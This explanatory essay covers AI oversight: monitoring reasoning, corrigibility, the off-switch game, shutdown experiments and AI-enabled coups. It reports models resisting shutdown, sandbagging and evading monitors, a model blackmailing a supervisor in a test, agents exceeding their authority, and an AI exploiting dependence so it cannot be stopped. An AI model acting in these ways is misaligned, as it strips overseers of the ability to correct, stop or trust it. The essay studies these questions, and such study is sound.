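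Monitoring a model's reasoning has since become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack reports that the reasoning was harder to monitor at most output lengths.

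OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This could well reflect a real improvement, or the monitor may be missing more, and it becomes harder to tell which if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning.

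Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so more of the computation can happen before it produces any text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies may extend the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could fall behind competitors that don't.

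The problem of the two reporters also applies to written reasoning. If developers punish a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, they may teach it to reason well or to write what people approve of. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build an AI that has no goals to hide. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by AI agents.

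If this approach worked, it would rule out an adviser that waits for a chance to pursue its own goals, because the system would have none. The system could still be a human simulator, since it could have learned to say what people would believe without having any goals. Like Bostrom's oracle, it could also end up directing people if they always did what its answers implied.

Companies may not want an AI that only answers questions. They pay for AI that gets things done, and a few lines of code could turn a good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. So using a Scientist AI as a guardrail may be more practical. The health authority could have asked a Scientist AI how likely the hospital was to close if the clerk sent 400 patients elsewhere, but somebody would have had to think of the question. A guardrail that checked every instruction for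 such risks would catch more of them. People would still have to decide which outcomes it checked for and how high a risk should block an instruction, and to judge whether its estimates were right.

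## Keeping the power to overrule the AI

Spotting a bad direction helps only if people can then overrule the AI that gave it. Their ability to do so depends partly on how the AI responds and partly on how much they have come to need it.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the kind of AI that people could overrule. A corrigible AI accepts correction, change or shutdown by its programmers, and meets at least four conditions:

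- It tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

An AI that writes a government's budget could break the second condition by falsely telling ministers that the country would go bankrupt without the AI, even if it never interfered with its off switch.

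Corrigibility is attractive because programmers don't have to get an AI's goals right the first time. As Nayebi (2026) points out, corrigibility is a safety target that doesn't require anyone to specify all of human values.

An AI has a reason to resist being overruled, because most goals are easier to achieve if nobody stops you. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This argument doesn't assume that an AI fears death or has a survival instinct. It also applies to changing an AI's goal. If an AI aims to raise the published employment figure, it will be less likely to achieve that once ministers retrain it to create real jobs. So it has a reason to prevent the retraining, even if it knows that they wanted real jobs all along.

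An obvious way to keep an AI from resisting shutdown is to reward it for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that, depending on the size of the reward, this can give the AI a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it. Suppose an AI expects 10 points if it keeps running, and there is a 30% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It can give up 1 point to mislead them, which cuts that chance to 10%, or to alarm them, which raises it to 90%. If shutdown is worth 2 points, the AI expects 8.2 points from misleading them and 7.6 from leaving them alone. If shutdown is worth 20 points, it expects 18 points from alarming them and 13 from leaving them alone.

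If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the AI gains nothing from either trick. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working, and the third condition requires it to do so. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

### Doubts about the instrumental argument

David Thorstad, who also argued against an intelligence explosion, thinks the instrumental argument needs much more support than it has. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an AI may have many goals at once, and staying on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. He also considers only shutdown requests that would avert an existential catastrophe. Most goals would suffer in such a catastrophe, which could give an AI a reason to comply.

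Thorstad makes a similar reply to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thorstad says this describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, especially as the request is evidence that something has gone wrong. Thornley showed that AI may not be fully aligned, but Thorstad thinks that is a long way from catastrophe, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him.

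This is a fair objection to inferring extinction from imperfect alignment. But people need an off switch most when an AI doesn't care enough about what they want, and Thorstad's reply works only if it does. People also want to overrule an AI on much smaller matters. If a minister's AI budget adviser resists correction, the minister has a serious problem even if the AI would never hurt anyone.

Thornley and others have tried to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. In simple games on a grid, an agent collects coins and can press a button to get more time. After training, it chooses at random between the short game and the long one, then collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If the long game offered 1,000 coins and the short one offered one, the agent would still choose the short game about half the time.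 Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely AI is to resist shutdown.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give an AI its own incentive to let people stop it. Their robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

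Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If it acts alone, it expects

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it defers to someone who always judges correctly, it expects 7, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she errs 20% of the time, it expects

0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4

That is still much better than acting alone. But the comparison changes as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

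| Probability that the action is good | Act alone | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main theorem is that a robot always does at least as well by deferring to a person who never errs as by acting alone. If the person errs 20% of the time, the robot does better by bypassing her once it is more than about 89% sure that its action is good. When the robot is 70% sure, she is still worth consulting even if she is wrong 46% of the time, but when it is 99% sure, she would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time.

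So the robot has less reason to accept being overruled as it becomes more certain of its own judgment. This is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child turn it off. A superintelligence might regard every adult in much the same way, and on many questions it might be right.

One reply is to keep the AI uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are fallible, an AI with no uncertainty will disable its off switch. But some uncertainty isn't enough, because the robot in the table still bypasses the fallible person at 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot will be less useful if it is less confident than its evidence justifies, so its makers have a reason to make it more confident.

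The robot can also be sure of the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in the reward function can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the programmers forgot to include the harm that makes the action worth −20, the robot would regard any attempt to stop it as the person's mistake. Soares and colleagues had already imagined an AI that maximizes people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and want to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

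In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting for her decision. They also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to find out might disable the off switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the game also assumes the person knows what the action is worth. If the action is a pension policy whose effects take 20 years to appear, her judgment may be no better than a coin toss. Deferring to her would then be worth 0.5 to the robot, while acting alone would be worth 1, even if the robot is only 70% sure the action is good.

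### Shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether thirteen models would let themselves be shut down. Each model solved maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

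Telling models in the prompt to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other lowered its rate to 2%.

Critics said the instructions were ambiguous, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems it had been told to solve. When a team at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, the models stopped resisting, even when the team said it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished their work.

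These results are strong evidence against a general drive to survive in these models, but weaker evidence against the instrumental argument that models would resist a shutdown that interfered with their task. They show that a clear instruction can outweigh that incentive, at least in current models. This is reassuring if more capable models also follow such instructions as people intend them. If they don't, people would have to foresee every way a model could resist and forbid each one.

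Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) removed some of the ambiguity from such tests. The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of AI agents working on software tasks. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request, such as a plain order to stop or a warning that the budget had nearly run out.

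The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests in each of the three settings. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

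These rates are low, but a company may run many agents. If it told 30,000 of them to stop and 0.8% didn't, 240 would carry on. The company could presumably repeat the request or cut those agents off, so failing this test doesn't make an agent unstoppable.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same benchmark rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some suspicion of unsigned requests is sensible, though, because anyone could have written them, and an agent that stops for anyone lets strangers overrule its owner. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

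Agents have also exceeded their authority outside shutdown experiments. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026).

### The cost of using the switch

An AI could meet every condition of corrigibility and still be impossible to stop in practice, because people couldn't bear the consequences of stopping it. Perez, a legal scholar, compares AI with older machines. Pressing the red button on an escalator is usually safe. Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak that operators fear, so they have to shut it down in stages. Halting one train disrupts others across the network. An AI that directs thousands of people would be more like the plant or the railway than the escalator.

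Lawmakers have begun to require off switches but have given little attention to the disruption a shutdown could cause. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

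The more people depend on an AI, the more evidence they need before they switch it off. Suppose officials fear that an AI which runs hospitals, payrolls and the electricity grid will do £200 billion of damage. Stopping it in its first year would cost £1 billion, because the staff who used to do the work are still around. Stopping it after twenty years would cost £50 billion. Officials who compare only expected costs should stop the AI in the first year if they think the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, but after twenty years only if they think it is above 25%. If they can't check most of what the AI does, they may never have evidence that strong.

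It is much easier to stop an AI early, before people depend on it. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. One of the models had been public for only three days. The government would have found it much harder to give the same order if hospitals had relied on that model for years.

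A misaligned AI can also exploit people's dependence on it by doing such good work that nobody dares to use its off switch, which is safer for the AI than disabling the switch. An aligned AI would become just as hard to stop without intending to, so monitors looking for sabotage would find nothing wrong in either case.

People can make overruling the AI easier by practising without it. A finance ministry could write every fifth budget itself and keep enough staff to do so. Perez argues for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Such fallbacks would look wasteful in years when nothing went wrong, and a ministry short of money would be tempted to cut them. Switching to another company's AI or, like Turing's mechanic, returning the machine to an earlier state would be cheaper, but neither works if the other AI or the earlier version has the same fault.

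### Who may overrule the AI

Perhaps nobody has the power to stop an AI agent completely. Its developer can stop the model from producing anything new, but the program that runs the agent may still carry out instructions it already has. The business that uses the agent can cut off one of its tools, but the program may find another. A cloud company can shut down the server, but someone can start the program elsewhere. None of them can recall a payment or an email that has already been sent. No law that Perez surveyed provides for stopping an agent at several of these points at once.

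Perez also had two AI models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. When the harm came from physical systems or agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them. With deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, somebody usually had the means but no clear authority to use them. AI models' classifications of brief incident reports are rough evidence, but they suggest that a better off switch alone wouldn't be enough.

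Giving one body the power to stop everything would solve this problem but could create a worse one, in which the AI directs most people while obeying a few. The risk is greater if the same body can also tell the AI what to do. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need.

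The report describes three ways this could happen. First, a head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI that is loyal to him personally. Second, someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that armies and governments later adopt. Third, a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The first and third could work with AI that openly does what the people it works for ask, so ordinary tests for misalignment might find nothing.

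Corrigibility doesn't prevent a dictator from taking control of an AI, and it can make doing so easier. An AI that accepts every correction from its principals will also accept retraining that makes it loyal to a dictator. The power to stop an AI is safer to share widely than the power to redirect it. A country could let a court, the legislature or the developer each halt a system, but require all three to agree before anyone changed its goals. Even this arrangement is risky, since any one of them could shut down a hospital's AI to get its way. Companies that reserve certain decisions for people also have to choose who makes them.

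Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks success in controlling AI would bring this danger. If companies aligned superintelligence, he wrote in September 2026, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", with AI systems obedient to "a tiny handful of people". His post appears in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The danger would be smaller if several rival companies and governments had comparable systems, though they might face more pressure to cut corners on safety.

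The few leaders who had gained power at everyone else's expense might in turn lose it to the AI if they came to follow its plans without being able to judge them.

### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that companies should build only "a subordinate, controllable AI" that always works for people. He wants systems that mostly specialize in one field and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at best. He thinks specialized systems like this are easier to contain than one that can do everything.

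Specialization is the strongest part of the proposal, because a system that only diagnoses illness would be poorly equipped to run a government. But such a system isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so building it safely wouldn't show that anyone could control one. Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, and pushes back in their best interests, which is a broad role. Caps and resets are supposed to limit the influence of just this kind of adviser, one that has accumulated years of knowledge about a person.

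For more general systems, "subordinate" describes a goal rather than a method of achieving it. Suleyman admits that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. They would have to keep it under control "constantly, in perpetuity", he writes, and so would every other company and government. Kokotajlo's warning applies here too, since a subordinate AI has to be subordinate to somebody. Bostrom's argument for a sovereign also implies that an AI which always obeys will carry out its masters' moral mistakes.

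Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and says companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Microsoft can restrict its own systems, but without that coordination its customers could buy a less restricted system from another company.
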